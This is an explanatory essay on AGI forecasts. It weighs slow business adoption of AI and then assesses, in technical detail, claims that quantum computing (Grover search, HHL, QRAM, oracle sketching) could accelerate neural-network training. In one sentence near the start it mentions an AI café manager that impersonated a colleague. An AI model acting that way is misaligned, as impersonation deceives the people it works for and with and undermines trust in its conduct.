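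Coding agents already work a little like this. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. But agents are spreading unevenly. The share of large organisations using them beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. If agents were as easy to take on as employees, small firms should be catching up, since they have fewer old systems and committees to slow them down.

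The comparison with employees also assumes that AI is more reliable than it is now. Employers can usually trust new staff with bank accounts and customers, but the AI café manager Mona impersonated a colleague. Better models may fix this, but the law would still require a licensed doctor to sign prescriptions, and someone would still have to build the robots needed for physical work. The delay could therefore shrink to a year or two in software and consulting and remain much longer in medicine and construction.

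New companies could avoid reorganisation by building around AI from the start. Allen cites research that found a jump in new AI-related businesses in 2023, and younger firms tend to use AI more. Relying on new companies may well be faster than waiting for old ones to change, although new competitors usually need years to take most of a market.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest as a guide to when AGI will arrive, because AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. They can use a new model in their own research on the day it is ready, and their staff already know how it works. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, while about three-quarters of US businesses didn't use AI. AGI could still arrive by 2030 even if hospitals and law firms take until the 2050s to reorganise. Slow adoption would delay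 AGI mainly by leaving AI companies with less money for chips.

Some results also need very little adoption. A mathematical proof is complete once someone has checked it, but a new drug designed by the same AI would still need years of trials. So even if AI greatly sped up research, it wouldn't transform every field at once.

### Adoption as evidence about dates

Adoption so far shouldn't move a forecast of AGI by 2030 much in either direction. The surveys of 2026 would probably show many users, few daily users and small effects on profit whether AGI were going to arrive in 2029 or 2045, because organisations are still adjusting to models that already exist.

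Adoption provides some evidence of what AI can do today. Employers would save a lot of money if current models could replace whole jobs, and some, such as small software companies, could make the change quickly. Few have done so, which suggests that the models still can't do most whole jobs. This is consistent with their poor results on messy work. It is evidence against the view that AGI is already here, but provides little evidence about how fast models will improve.

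The industries with the fewest obstacles to using AI will be the most informative to watch over the next few years. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use AI. If agents became good enough to act as staff, these firms should be able to produce much more without hiring, well before hospitals or builders could. Weaker hiring alone wouldn't show that this had happened, because high interest rates or poor sales could also cause it.

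Current adoption is a better guide to the date of economic transformation, and it points to a date after 2030. At the present pace, nearly half of US businesses still won't use AI by 2030, and executives expect productivity gains of less than half a per cent a year. Transformation by 2030 would require AI that spreads in a way no earlier technology has, and that arrives early enough to do so in time.

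## Whether a quantum computer could speed up neural networks

AI revenue pays for more ordinary chips, but the popular forecast of AGI by 2030 also relies on quantum computers to train or run neural networks faster than those chips can. Orzel (2025) suggests in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI* that this idea is so common because AI needs an enormous amount of calculation and quantum computers have a reputation for calculating fast. But a quantum computer running a phone game, for instance, would go through the same steps as the phone and take much longer over each one.

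Orzel, a physicist, acknowledges that the two fields both rely heavily on linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Several quantum algorithms need fewer steps than ordinary methods for operations that AI uses. In their November 2025 survey, *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues weighed the steps each algorithm saves against the additional resources each step requires.

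### The cost of one quantum operation

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 10¹³ times as many operations on graphics chips as on a quantum computer. They start with superconducting machines, which are among the fastest quantum computers and run at about two million operations a second. Error correction slows them roughly a hundredfold, to about 20,000 reliable operations a second. IBM charges $1.60 a second for a 27-qubit processor, and working on several qubits at once brings this to around 10⁵ operations per dollar. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 to $4 an hour, or about 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.

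The same gap has three causes. A factor of about 10³ arises because a quantum operation takes longer than an arithmetic operation on a chip, and error correction contributes another factor of 10². The remaining 10⁸ arises because a dollar rents so much parallel computation on graphics chips.

This is a rough estimate, and it favors the quantum computer by counting one quantum gate as equal to one multiplication on a chip, although multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds of gates. But today's prices are for experimental machines and could fall quickly.

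A quantum algorithm is worth using only if it reduces the work by more than this factor of 10¹³. The reduction grows with the size of the problem, N, so each algorithm has a break-even size. The table leaves out constant factors and everything else that doesn't depend on N.

| Proposed use | Ordinary steps | Quantum steps | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search N options (Grover) | N | √N | 10²⁶ options |
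| Multiply two N × N matrices | N³ | N² | N = 10¹³ |
| Compare N tokens with one another (attention) | N² | N^1.5 | 10²⁶ tokens |
| Solve N linear equations (HHL) | N | log N | About 5 × 10¹⁴ equations |

### Grover search for settings and actions

Grover's algorithm finds one marked item in an unsorted list of N items. It starts with all the items in an equal superposition, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. Each round then flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and reflects every amplitude about the average. In the first round, the flip puts the marked item's amplitude far below the average, so the reflection raises it to about 3/√N and lowers the others slightly. After about 0.8 × √N rounds, a measurement almost certainly returns the marked item. For a list of a million items, 785 rounds replace an average of 500,000 ordinary checks.

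A developer might use a version that finds the best item in a list to choose training settings, such as the step size, or to choose an agent's next action. The break-even size for such a search follows from:

10¹³ × √N = N, so √N = 10¹³ and N = 10²⁶

The largest search for settings that Gundlach and colleagues know of ran several hundred experiments. In one place they put the break-even size at 10²⁴ instead, which makes no practical difference. For choosing actions, they find that an agent would need more than 10²⁰ options to break even.

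Time is another obstacle because Grover's rounds have to run one after another. A search of 10²⁶ options takes about 10¹³ rounds. Even if each round were a single operation, that would take about 16 years at 20,000 operations a second. The researchers set a limit of one month for a calculation of this kind, and in that time the machine could search only about 10²¹ options. Graphics chips could check that many one by one for a few thousand dollars. Spiropulu and Neven, who are far more optimistic about quantum AI, also note that a quadratic speedup becomes apparent only over long run times.

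Grover's algorithm also fails easily if the check is unreliable. Training the same network twice with the same settings usually gives slightly different losses, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A developer would have to remove that randomness and find a small sample that represents the whole training set.

More fundamentally, Grover's algorithm speeds up blind search, but training a large neural network uses the slope of the loss to determine which way to move each weight. Gundlach and colleagues see some hope for networks whose weights can take only two values, because the number of possible combinations is enormous. But that number doubles with each added weight, so a month of Grover search would cover a network of about 70 weights, while the large language model DeepSeek V3 has more than 600 billion.

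### Multiplying matrices

Training and running a neural network consist mostly of multiplying matrices, so a quantum speed-up for matrix multiplication would matter much more than one for choosing settings. The textbook method takes about N³ steps to multiply two N × N matrices, because the result has N² entries and each requires N multiplications. Mathematicians have found methods that take about N^2.8 and N^2.37 steps, but the fastest are only of theoretical interest.

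One quantum method multiplies two N × N matrices in about N²/ε steps, where ε is the error allowed in the answer. It stores a row of one matrix and a column of the other as quantum states and estimates how much they overlap. That gives one entry of the result without doing all N multiplications. If the matrices start as ordinary data, the method also needs quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed device for looking up many stored items in superposition, which nobody has built at a useful scale.

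Leaving accuracy aside, the break-even size is:

10¹³ × N² = N³, so N = 10¹³

Each of those matrices would have 10²⁶ entries. Large models use dimensions in the tens of thousands, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses about 16,000. At that size, the quantum method takes 16,000 times fewer steps, but each step costs 10¹³ times more, so the total cost would be about 600 million times higher. If graphics chips stopped improving today and quantum operations halved in price every year, the quantum computer would take 29 years to match the chips on cost. Allowing an error of 1% makes the cost gap another hundred times larger.

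Attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with every other, takes about N² steps for N tokens. A quantum version takes about N^1.5 if each token has a strong connection to only a few others. This speedup would outweigh the quantum version's extra overhead only for a text of at least 10²⁶ tokens, about 200 billion times as many as the indexed web holds.

Another proposal would train the whole network using quantum estimates of overlap. In ordinary training, the number of steps is proportional to the number of examples times the number of connections. In the quantum method, it depends on the number of neurons instead of connections, which saves a factor of about 16,000 in a network like Llama's, but it also grows with the number of examples to the power of 1.5. If each of 10¹³ training tokens counts as an example, the higher exponent adds a factor of about three million.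 The quantum method would then need roughly 200 times as many steps as ordinary training, without accounting for slower hardware.

### Solving equations with the HHL algorithm

The HHL algorithm, named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, offers a much bigger speedup. It solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known list of N numbers and x is the unknown list. Fitting a line to data requires solving such a system, as do some methods of training a network. A good method on an ordinary computer takes time roughly proportional to N, while HHL takes time proportional to log N. For a trillion equations, log₂ N is about 40.

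The algorithm stores b in the amplitudes of a quantum state, so 40 qubits can hold a trillion numbers. It then separates that state into directions that A only stretches or shrinks, reverses that scaling in each direction, and recombines them. This produces a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x. A user can't read those entries directly. Repeated runs can estimate one summary, such as a weighted average, but recovering all N entries takes at least about N steps, which loses the exponential speedup.

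Gundlach and colleagues list further conditions, most of them from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The user must be able to prepare b quickly. A must consist mostly of zeros, and it must not stretch some directions far more than others, since a small error in b would then cause a large error in x. The condition number measures this unevenness, and the running time grows with it. If the condition number grows in proportion to N, the exponential advantage disappears.

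HHL also keeps its exponential advantage only if A can't be summarised by a few patterns. This condition emerged from work on recommending films. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for the task that was exponentially faster than any known ordinary method. It treated users' tastes as a large grid of films and viewers that a few broad patterns could summarise, and it sampled a good recommendation instead of filling in the grid. Aaronson suggested the problem to a student, Ewin Tang, who was 18 when she proved in 2018 that an ordinary computer could do the job nearly as fast, according to Quanta Magazine's *Major Quantum Computing Advance Made Obsolete by Teenager* (2018). Other researchers then extended her idea to linear equations.

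The most ambitious use of HHL is an algorithm for training certain very wide and deep networks, which Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum AI laboratory, developed with two colleagues. Spiropulu and Neven compare its cost with that of ordinary training as follows, for n training examples, about n weights and t passes through the data:

ordinary steps: t × n²

quantum steps: n + t × log n

The first n is the number of steps needed to load the data into a quantum memory, which has to happen only once. With a trillion examples and a single pass, ordinary training takes 10²⁴ steps and the quantum method takes 10¹². But those 10¹² steps are equivalent to 10²⁵ ordinary ones if loading an example takes as much work as one quantum operation. The quantum method would be more efficient if developers reused the stored data many times.

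According to Gundlach and colleagues, the method would also produce only the answers a trained network would give, not weights that someone could copy to an ordinary chip. Its inventors checked the conditions it requires on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, but nobody knows whether larger problems meet them. A separate proposal is claimed to offer an exponential saving for ordinary networks, but it requires most weights to be zero and learning to proceed in small steps. Gundlach and colleagues are "highly skeptical" of such claims.

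HHL could also make Newton's method practical for training, but it isn't clear that this would be faster than ordinary training. Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, so it needs fewer steps, but each step involves a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10²³ entries for DeepSeek V3. A quantum computer might handle the matrix quickly, but getting the weights in and out would still take time proportional to their number, which is about as long as an ordinary training step takes.

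The most promising use of these algorithms may be grouping similar documents, which developers do to remove duplicates and choose training data. Language datasets contain more than 10¹³ tokens, so a method whose running time barely grows with the size of the dataset could eventually be useful. It would need a working QRAM and data that fall into clearly separate groups. Better data selection would make training more efficient, but the training itself would still run on ordinary chips.

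### How firm the survey's conclusion is

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if hardware keeps improving at its present rate, quantum computers won't meaningfully affect deep learning in the next decade or two. Their forecasts count a use as practical only when the problem is past its break-even size, the machine has enough qubits, and the calculation finishes within a month, or about a year for a complete training run.

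They assume that superconducting machines keep improving along past trends and that the known step counts don't change. They also set the algorithms' constant factors to one, because nobody knows the real values. When they varied the constants from a thousandth to 10,000, quantum matrix multiplication still became worthwhile only after 2050 in nearly every case. Faster operations helped more than faster growth in the number of qubits, which made little difference because the calculations run out of time before they run out of qubits.

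The researchers also give several reasons why they could be wrong:

- Programmers may find much better algorithms once they have large machines to experiment on.
- Graphics chips may stop improving in the 2030s, although optical or brain-like chips could take over from them.
- Quantum methods without a known step count, including some that run on today's noisy machines, may turn out to work well.
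- Photonic quantum computers, which use light, may run faster than superconducting ones.

These are reasonable grounds for doubt about 2040, but they barely affect a forecast for 2030, because the first requires large machines to exist already and the second describes the next decade. Other hardware doesn't obviously solve the problem either. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one leading trapped-ion machine is about a thousand times slower than superconducting machines and a thousand times more expensive per operation. Neutral-atom machines are cheaper to rent than superconducting ones but about ten times slower.

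A 2024 article by David Wakeham for PennyLane, a quantum software project, shows how much depends on these assumptions. Wakeham supposed that a quantum computer could speed up training as much as Grover's algorithm speeds up search, which would cut the number of operations to roughly its square root. He used a rumoured figure of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations for training GPT-4, several times higher than Epoch AI's estimate. The square root of that figure is about 1.2 × 10¹³, and a quantum computer running a billion operations a second would finish that many in about three hours.

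That speed is a theoretical maximum for a machine without noise. At 20,000 operations a second, the same training would take about 19 years. At IBM's 2024 prices, it would cost about $12 billion, compared with the $100 million or more that OpenAI spent. Better hardware would improve these figures, but no known algorithm gives such a saving for training as a whole.

### Neural networks made of quantum circuits

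Researchers can also build a neural network from quantum operations instead of speeding up an ordinary one. Each operation rotates one or more qubits by an adjustable angle, and these angles replace the weights. A quantum computer runs the circuit and measures the result, and an ordinary computer adjusts the angles to reduce the loss. Small circuits of this kind already run on noisy quantum computers. Nobody knows in general whether such circuits would save any steps, or how many, so they are not in the table of break-even sizes.

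Training often gets stuck on barren plateaus, regions where the loss is almost flat in every direction. In a large circuit with random starting angles, the measured result is an average over so many possible states that changing one angle hardly affects it. The typical slope halves with every two qubits added. Each run of the circuit gives a random outcome, so the computer has to average many runs to detect a small slope. Detecting a slope half as large takes four times as many runs, so the number of runs doubles with every added qubit. At 50 qubits, measuring a single slope would take around 10¹⁵ runs, or more than 30 years at a million runs a second.

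Shallower or more carefully designed circuits can avoid the plateaus. But ordinary computers can often simulate the simpler circuits, which removes the reason for using a quantum computer.

A second problem is that backpropagation has no efficient quantum version, according to *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence*, a white paper by European specialists (Acampora, Ambainis and colleagues, 2025). Backpropagation is the backward pass that gives an ordinary computer the slopes for all the weights with about as much computation as a few forward runs. It relies on stored intermediate results, but a quantum computer can't copy its intermediate states, and measuring them destroys them. The usual alternative is to run the circuit separately for each angle. For a circuit with a trillion angles, one training step would require about two trillion different settings, each run many times.

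Size is also a problem for language models. Current models represent each token with about 10,000 numbers, and in most proposed quantum transformers each number needs its own qubit. Wakeham therefore expected even a small quantum language model to need about 10,000 logical qubits. Researchers can pack the numbers into far fewer qubits, but with too little accuracy for a modern model.

In *Better than classical?* (2024), Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld simulated 12 popular quantum models and tested them on 160 small datasets, where the task was to sort examples into two classes. Ordinary machine learning models, used without special tuning, did better overall. When the researchers removed entanglement, the correlations between qubits that ordinary bits can't reproduce, many of the quantum models did as well as before or better, so their performance didn't depend on this quantum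 effect.

The study could include only circuits small enough for an ordinary computer to simulate, so it doesn't show how a large quantum network would perform. Spiropulu and Neven point out that researchers learned by experiment that ordinary neural networks work, and still can't fully explain why. Quantum networks might also improve with size. This is a fair argument for building bigger machines, but it gives no reason to expect success by 2030. Acampora and colleagues report early signs of an advantage on specific problems and think a clearer one will probably require large fault-tolerant machines, which they call a longer-term objective.

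### Optimisation and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Training is a form of optimisation, the search for the best of many possible solutions. Spiropulu and Neven argue, citing two algorithms, that quantum computers will give AI better solutions to hard optimisation problems, sometimes in exponentially fewer steps.

Decoded quantum interferometry prepares a superposition in which better solutions have larger amplitudes, so a measurement is likely to return a good one. To prepare it, the computer has to solve a related problem, removing errors from a coded message. The method works well when the code's structure makes this easy, as it does for the problem of finding a polynomial that passes through as many permitted values as possible. On this problem, the method has an exponential advantage over the best ordinary methods known, but a better ordinary method could remove that advantage, as Tang's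 did for recommendations.

The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA) alternates two operations. One changes each solution's amplitude according to its score, and the other mixes the solutions so that good ones reinforce one another. Spiropulu and Neven cite a new result on dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. It applies to networks that have no short loops and exactly three links at every point. In their table of caveats, they say that savings larger than quadratic are established only for "very specific optimization problems". Training a language model isn't one of them, and it requires only good weights, not the best possible ones.

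Their case also assumes that the time ordinary computers need to find the best solution to hard problems grows exponentially with the problem's size. The Exponential Time Hypothesis made this precise for 3-SAT puzzles with n variables. It held that, for some fixed number s above zero, no method can solve every such puzzle in fewer than about 2^(s × n) steps. The refutations of October 2026 show that, however small s is, some method takes fewer steps when n is large enough.

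OpenAI's version also counts all the solutions exactly and uses a modest amount of memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. It works for any fixed number of variables per condition, not just three. Many other problems translate into 3-SAT without growing much, so the premise fails for those too.

The new methods still take more than polynomial time, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains, so the refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP. It also doesn't make 3-SAT easy in practice. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper explicitly doesn't address practical solving. A method that takes less than exponential time can still be too slow to use. Ordinary methods for factoring large numbers have been faster than exponential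 for decades, yet Spiropulu and Neven estimate that a supercomputer would take trillions of years to factor a 2,048-bit number.

The refutation means that a quantum computer has to beat faster ordinary methods to offer a speed-up. With 100 variables, trying every setting takes about 10³⁰ steps, and Grover search takes about 10¹⁵. But even before 2026, ordinary computers didn't need to try every setting. One method listed in Kovacs-Deak (2021) takes about 1.308ⁿ steps for n variables, or 5 × 10¹¹ for 100, which is fewer than plain Grover search. Combining quantum search with that method would take about 700,000 steps, ignoring smaller factors. For large enough n, the 2026 methods need fewer steps than either quantum approach. The refutation doesn't rule out an even faster quantum version of the new methods.

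### What the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem rules out

A theorem proved in November 2026 shows that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, quantum computers can't exponentially reduce the number of times an algorithm reads its input. The limit applies only to reads, not to the algorithm's other work. Aaronson and Ambainis (2012) derived it in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* from a conjecture about polynomials, which they proposed in 2008 and which remained unproved for 18 years.

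If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial varies noticeably from one input to another, at least one bit has a large influence on it. An ordinary computer can therefore read that bit first and substitute its value into the polynomial. If the result still varies noticeably, the computer does the same with the next influential bit.

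After reading a number of bits at most polynomial in T, the ordinary computer can predict the quantum computer's answer for most inputs, because the remaining bits hardly matter. Lovett and Zhang (2022) proved part of what was needed to show this in *Fractional certificates for bounded functions*. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, built on their work to find a complete proof.

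Keller and Klein (2019) had announced a proof seven years earlier, in *Quantum speedups need structure*, but withdrew it within a month. Aaronson (2019), in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, had welcomed it before checking the details. The new proof has passed the automatic checker Lean.

The theorem does not rule out smaller speedups, including Grover's. Microsoft (2020) announced an earlier result that limits these speedups for unstructured problems. If a quantum computer needs T reads, an ordinary one needs at most about T⁴. Even with the largest speedup this allows, an overhead of 10¹³ means the quantum computer would be faster only when N exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁷.

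The theorem also allows exponential savings on rare inputs with a special structure. For example, the quantum algorithm for factoring looks for a repeating pattern in a sequence of numbers, and a random sequence almost never has one. The theorem counts only reads, so it doesn't limit savings in calculation. A computer can read a 2,048-bit number almost instantly, and the difficulty of factoring it is all in the calculation that follows. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* describes the result as closing off one line of research rather than every route to a quantum speed-up.

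Neural networks learn from text, images and code, which are far from random, so the theorem doesn't rule out an exponential quantum speed-up in training. But it counts against the popular idea that quantum computers would speed up AI simply by trying many possibilities at once, since that would work on random data too. An exponential speed-up would have to exploit some structure in the data or the network. The best-known algorithm that might do so is HHL, and Gundlach and colleagues think present and future deep learning problems are unlikely to meet its conditions.

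## Getting ordinary data into and out of a quantum computer

HHL's exponential saving applies only to the calculation, after the data have been loaded into the quantum computer and before anyone reads the answer. AI developers train models on trillions of tokens stored as ordinary bits. A quantum computer needs about n operations to load n unrelated items, because each operation can carry only a fixed amount of information. Even if the calculation then takes only log n steps, the whole job still takes about n.

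Loading a training set of 10¹³ tokens, at one token per operation and 20,000 reliable operations a second, would take about 16 years. A calculation that needs log₂ n steps for n tokens would then take about two thousandths of a second.

Reading out the answer causes a similar problem, as it does with HHL. A theorem called Holevo's bound limits the output of n qubits to at most n ordinary bits, so reading out a trillion numbers from 40 qubits would take at least 25 billion runs. Reading out all the weights of a language model would therefore cancel the exponential saving.

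Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, write that the quantum speed-up for linear equations frequently shrinks once the work a real problem requires is counted, though people outside the field often expect it to carry over to machine learning. The three Google researchers see better prospects in data that are quantum from the start, such as the states a physics experiment produces, because these don't need to be loaded. Theorists have proved exponential advantages for some such tasks. But today's language models learn from text and code, which would need to be loaded.

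### What QRAM would have to do

Many quantum algorithms for ordinary data assume that QRAM will solve the loading problem. An ordinary memory takes an address, i, and returns the item stored there, Tᵢ. QRAM would do this for a superposition of addresses:

a|1⟩|0⟩ + b|2⟩|0⟩ → a|1⟩|T₁⟩ + b|2⟩|T₂⟩

Looking up an item in memory is like following a path through a branching tree. The first bit of the address sends the request left or right at the first fork, the second bit does the same at the next, and so on. With a billion items, a request passes about 30 forks, and in an ordinary memory only those 30 need to act. A superposition of all the addresses takes every path, so all of the roughly one billion forks have to act. Jaques and Rattew (2023) remark in *QRAM* that "it performs all possible computations at once" is a classic misunderstanding of quantum computing, but comes closer to the truth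 for QRAM.

They also prove that better circuit design can't avoid the need for so many gates. A table of N bits can have 2^N different contents, and each needs its own circuit. Since the number of possible circuits grows roughly exponentially with the number of gates, most tables need about N gates. The proof covers circuits that make no measurements along the way.

Engineers could run the gates in parallel, so that a look-up among N cells takes only about log N time. But a quantum gate is usually a pulse of laser light or microwaves that a controller sends to a qubit, and error correction needs more electronics. A QRAM with a trillion cells would therefore need something like a trillion small ordinary processors.

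Jaques and Rattew show that for a broad class of matrix problems, including linear equations, those processors could usually find the answer about as fast as the quantum computer. If the quantum algorithm makes k look-ups, the processors multiply a matrix by a list of numbers about k times, and each multiplication takes about as long as one look-up. The quantum computer might keep an advantage for matrices that are mostly zeros, in a middle range of sizes where long wires are expensive but the speed of light doesn't yet matter.

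A passive QRAM would avoid the processors. A signal would find its own way through the memory without outside control, much as light passes through a set of lenses. But nothing could correct errors along the way, so the parts would have to be extremely reliable. In one of the more forgiving designs, the chance of an error in a look-up is roughly:

p × (log₂ N)²

Here p is the chance that a single part fails. The training data for Google's image generator Imagen took up about 2⁴³ bits, which makes the multiplier about 1,850. To keep errors to 1%, each part could fail no more than about five times in a million. The memory would also have to exchange states with error-corrected qubits without disturbing them.

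Jaques and Rattew conclude that existing proposals are unlikely to produce a large passive QRAM that uses few resources. They don't rule out a smaller or noisier version, since some machine learning tolerates errors well. Language models, for example, can still work reasonably well after developers round their weights to two bits. Designers of quantum factoring algorithms already plan to use look-up circuits, which need about one gate per bit, for tables of up to about 2²⁵ bits. Imagen's training set was about 260,000 times larger than a table of that size.

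### Training a wide network with QRAM

The training algorithm that Neven developed with two colleagues depends heavily on QRAM. Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd (2021), in *A quantum algorithm for training wide and deep classical neural networks*, start from a formula that gives an extremely wide network's average answer to a new example after training:

answer = k · K⁻¹ · y

The list y contains the n training labels, each +1 or −1. K is an n × n table of the network's similarity score for each pair of training examples, and k lists the scores between the new example and each training example. HHL can apply K⁻¹, the inverse of K, if K is mostly zeros and stretches all directions about equally. Adding layers to the network helps with both conditions because it lowers the scores between different examples, bringing the entries off K's diagonal close to zero.

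Spiropulu and Neven estimate that a quantum computer would take n + t × log n steps to load n training examples and make t passes through them, compared with t × n² steps for ordinary training. By that estimate, loading a trillion examples would take as many steps as 25 billion passes through them. The log n term is realistic only if someone builds a working quantum random-access memory (QRAM).

Each run also outputs only a yes-or-no label for one new example, and labelling another means repeating the calculation. A language model, by contrast, has to choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step. Gundlach and colleagues say the procedure can't formally count as a training method because it doesn't produce trained weights.

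Zlokapa and colleagues tested the conditions on up to 512 images of handwritten digits, in which the network had to tell an 8 from a 9. The number of measurements grew no faster than log n, as they had hoped. But a simplified version, which set every entry of K off the diagonal to zero, was just as accurate. This weakens the case for using a quantum computer, because the answer is then only the sign of a sum:

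k₁y₁ + k₂y₂ + … + kₙyₙ

An ordinary computer can estimate that sign by adding up a random sample of the terms. The sample needs about as many terms as the quantum method needs measurements to read out its answer, so the quantum method has no exponential advantage in this example. In a second test, with a different kind of network, keeping some of the other entries did improve accuracy, so this shortcut wouldn't be enough there.

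### Tang's ordinary algorithm

In 2018, Ewin Tang matched the quantum algorithm for film recommendations by using random sampling on an ordinary computer, an approach researchers call dequantization. The quantum algorithm assumed that a quantum memory already held the viewers' ratings. Jaques and Rattew explain that filling such a memory takes at least one step per rating, and that an ordinary computer can prepare the data for itself in a similar number of steps.

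For example, a quantum computer can store a list of the numbers 3 and 4 as the amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, and a measurement then returns the second item with probability 0.64. An ordinary computer can store the squares, 9 and 16, and pick the second item with probability 16/25, which is also 0.64. For a list of N numbers, it keeps subtotals of the squares in a tree, so each pick takes only about log N steps. If a few broad patterns summarise a table of film ratings, the computer can find them with a modest number of such picks and recommend a film without reading the whole table.

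A quantum computer with efficient QRAM could still be much faster than an ordinary computer running a dequantized algorithm. Where a quantum algorithm makes k look-ups, the number of steps in leading ordinary versions grows as k⁹. Ignoring constant factors, ten look-ups would correspond to a billion steps. Neither number depends much on the size of the data, so dequantization removes the exponential gap.

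The approach also doesn't work for every table. Zlokapa and colleagues argue that it can't handle their table, K, because no small set of patterns summarises it. That argument was strong in 2021, but newer methods for ordinary computers also work on some tables that are mostly zeros.

### How quantum oracle sketching works

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) presents a way to use ordinary data without storing them in a QRAM or anywhere else. It is the strongest theoretical result so far for quantum machine learning on ordinary data. The method is called quantum oracle sketching because it builds an approximate version of the "oracle", the operation through which a quantum algorithm accesses its data.

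Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, each labeled 0 or 1, and an algorithm needs to flip the sign of the amplitude of every item labeled 1. The computer receives items at random, one at a time, and discards each one after processing it. Whenever an item labeled 1 arrives, the computer rotates that item's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. After 100,000 samples, each item has arrived about 100 times, so the amplitude of each item labeled 1 has rotated about 180 degrees, which flips its sign. The amplitudes of items labeled 0 don't change.

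Some items arrive more often than others, so one amplitude might turn by 160 degrees and another by 200. Zhao and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to N/M, where N is the number of items and M the number of samples. The method needs only about N samples because updates for different items change different amplitudes, so errors don't build up across items. More general random updates would need about N² samples, which would cancel any advantage. A follow-up, *Four Ways to Stream* (2026), adapts the method to data in which every item appears a fixed number of times in random order.

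The quantum algorithm uses up a new set of samples each time it consults the data. If it does so Q times and can accept a total error of ε, it needs about this many samples:

M = N × Q² / ε

Ten uses with an error of 1% require 10,000 samples per item, ignoring constant factors. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any method of building the oracle from samples, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the square of Q.

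They also found a way to read out the results, using repeated measurements to produce a small model that runs on an ordinary computer. The model can label any number of new examples, as long as each has few non-zero features and isn't a borderline case. For these tasks, this removes one of the main weaknesses of the 2021 algorithm.

### A small quantum memory against a large ordinary one

The main theorem shows that a quantum computer whose memory size is polynomial in log N can estimate a property of the solution to N linear equations from about N samples. An ordinary computer with a memory size of N^0.99 can't do this from the same samples, and the same is true for any other exponent below 1. If N is a trillion, log₂ N is about 40 and N^0.99 is about 760 billion, though the theorem leaves out constant factors. Similar theorems cover sorting examples into two classes and reducing many features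 to one, but their memory sizes depend on the number of features, D, instead of N.

The proof uses problems in which every useful piece of information is scattered over a block of N noisy samples. A computer with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. It sees about M/N blocks, so it can collect roughly S × M/N bits in total. If the problem requires C bits, then:

S × M ≥ N × C, up to a constant factor

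For the problem Zhao and colleagues chose, C is nearly as large as N, so with about N samples, S must be nearly as large as N too. A quantum computer can solve the same problem by consulting the data a fixed number of times, however large N is.

This argument doesn't rely on any assumption about how fast ordinary computers can calculate, so a discovery like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis can't overturn it. That makes it firmer than most claims of an exponential quantum advantage.

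The theorem shows that some datasets are hard for small ordinary computers, but it doesn't show that real ones are. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated how much memory the quantum method would save on film reviews from IMDb and on gene activity in single blood cells, measured by RNA sequencing. The classification tests involved telling positive reviews from negative ones and distinguishing types of cell. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Ordinary streaming methods, which also discard each sample after use, needed about 10,000 times as much memory to perform as well. Methods that store the whole table needed about a million times as much, whether in ordinary memory or QRAM.

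For N examples with D features each, the classifier needs this many qubits, with each logarithm rounded up:

2 × log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 4

Here, s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column of the data. The formula gives 50 qubits for 50,000 examples, 100,000 features and an s of 1,000, and only 98 qubits for a trillion examples and a trillion features.

### What the memory saving costs

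Zhao and colleagues solved the problems exactly on ordinary computers, without using a quantum computer or simulating the full circuits. They credited the quantum method with the results because they had proved that it reaches the same solution with enough samples. They counted one logical qubit as one stored number. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes, much less than a phone's memory. The saving would matter only with far larger datasets.

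Larger datasets also take longer to process, because the number of samples still grows at least in proportion to the size of the data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory would need a similar number of steps and might finish sooner, since its operations are faster. In their tests, an ordinary streaming method came close to its final accuracy within tens of passes over the data, while a simple worst-case estimate for the quantum method is around 100 million passes. They warn that this estimate could be far too high, because a classifier can give the right label even when the calculation behind it is inaccurate.

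The method looks most useful where data arrive faster than anyone can store them, as in particle colliders and large telescopes. It has a further advantage if the data keep changing while the underlying pattern stays the same, because an ordinary computer with too little memory would then need a number of samples that grows faster than any fixed power of N.

The theorems don't cover large language models, which depend on word order and on many layers of non-linear calculation. The film classifier ignores word order because it only adds up a weight for each word. Developers also don't need to hold a whole dataset in memory to train a language model, because they feed in the text in batches.

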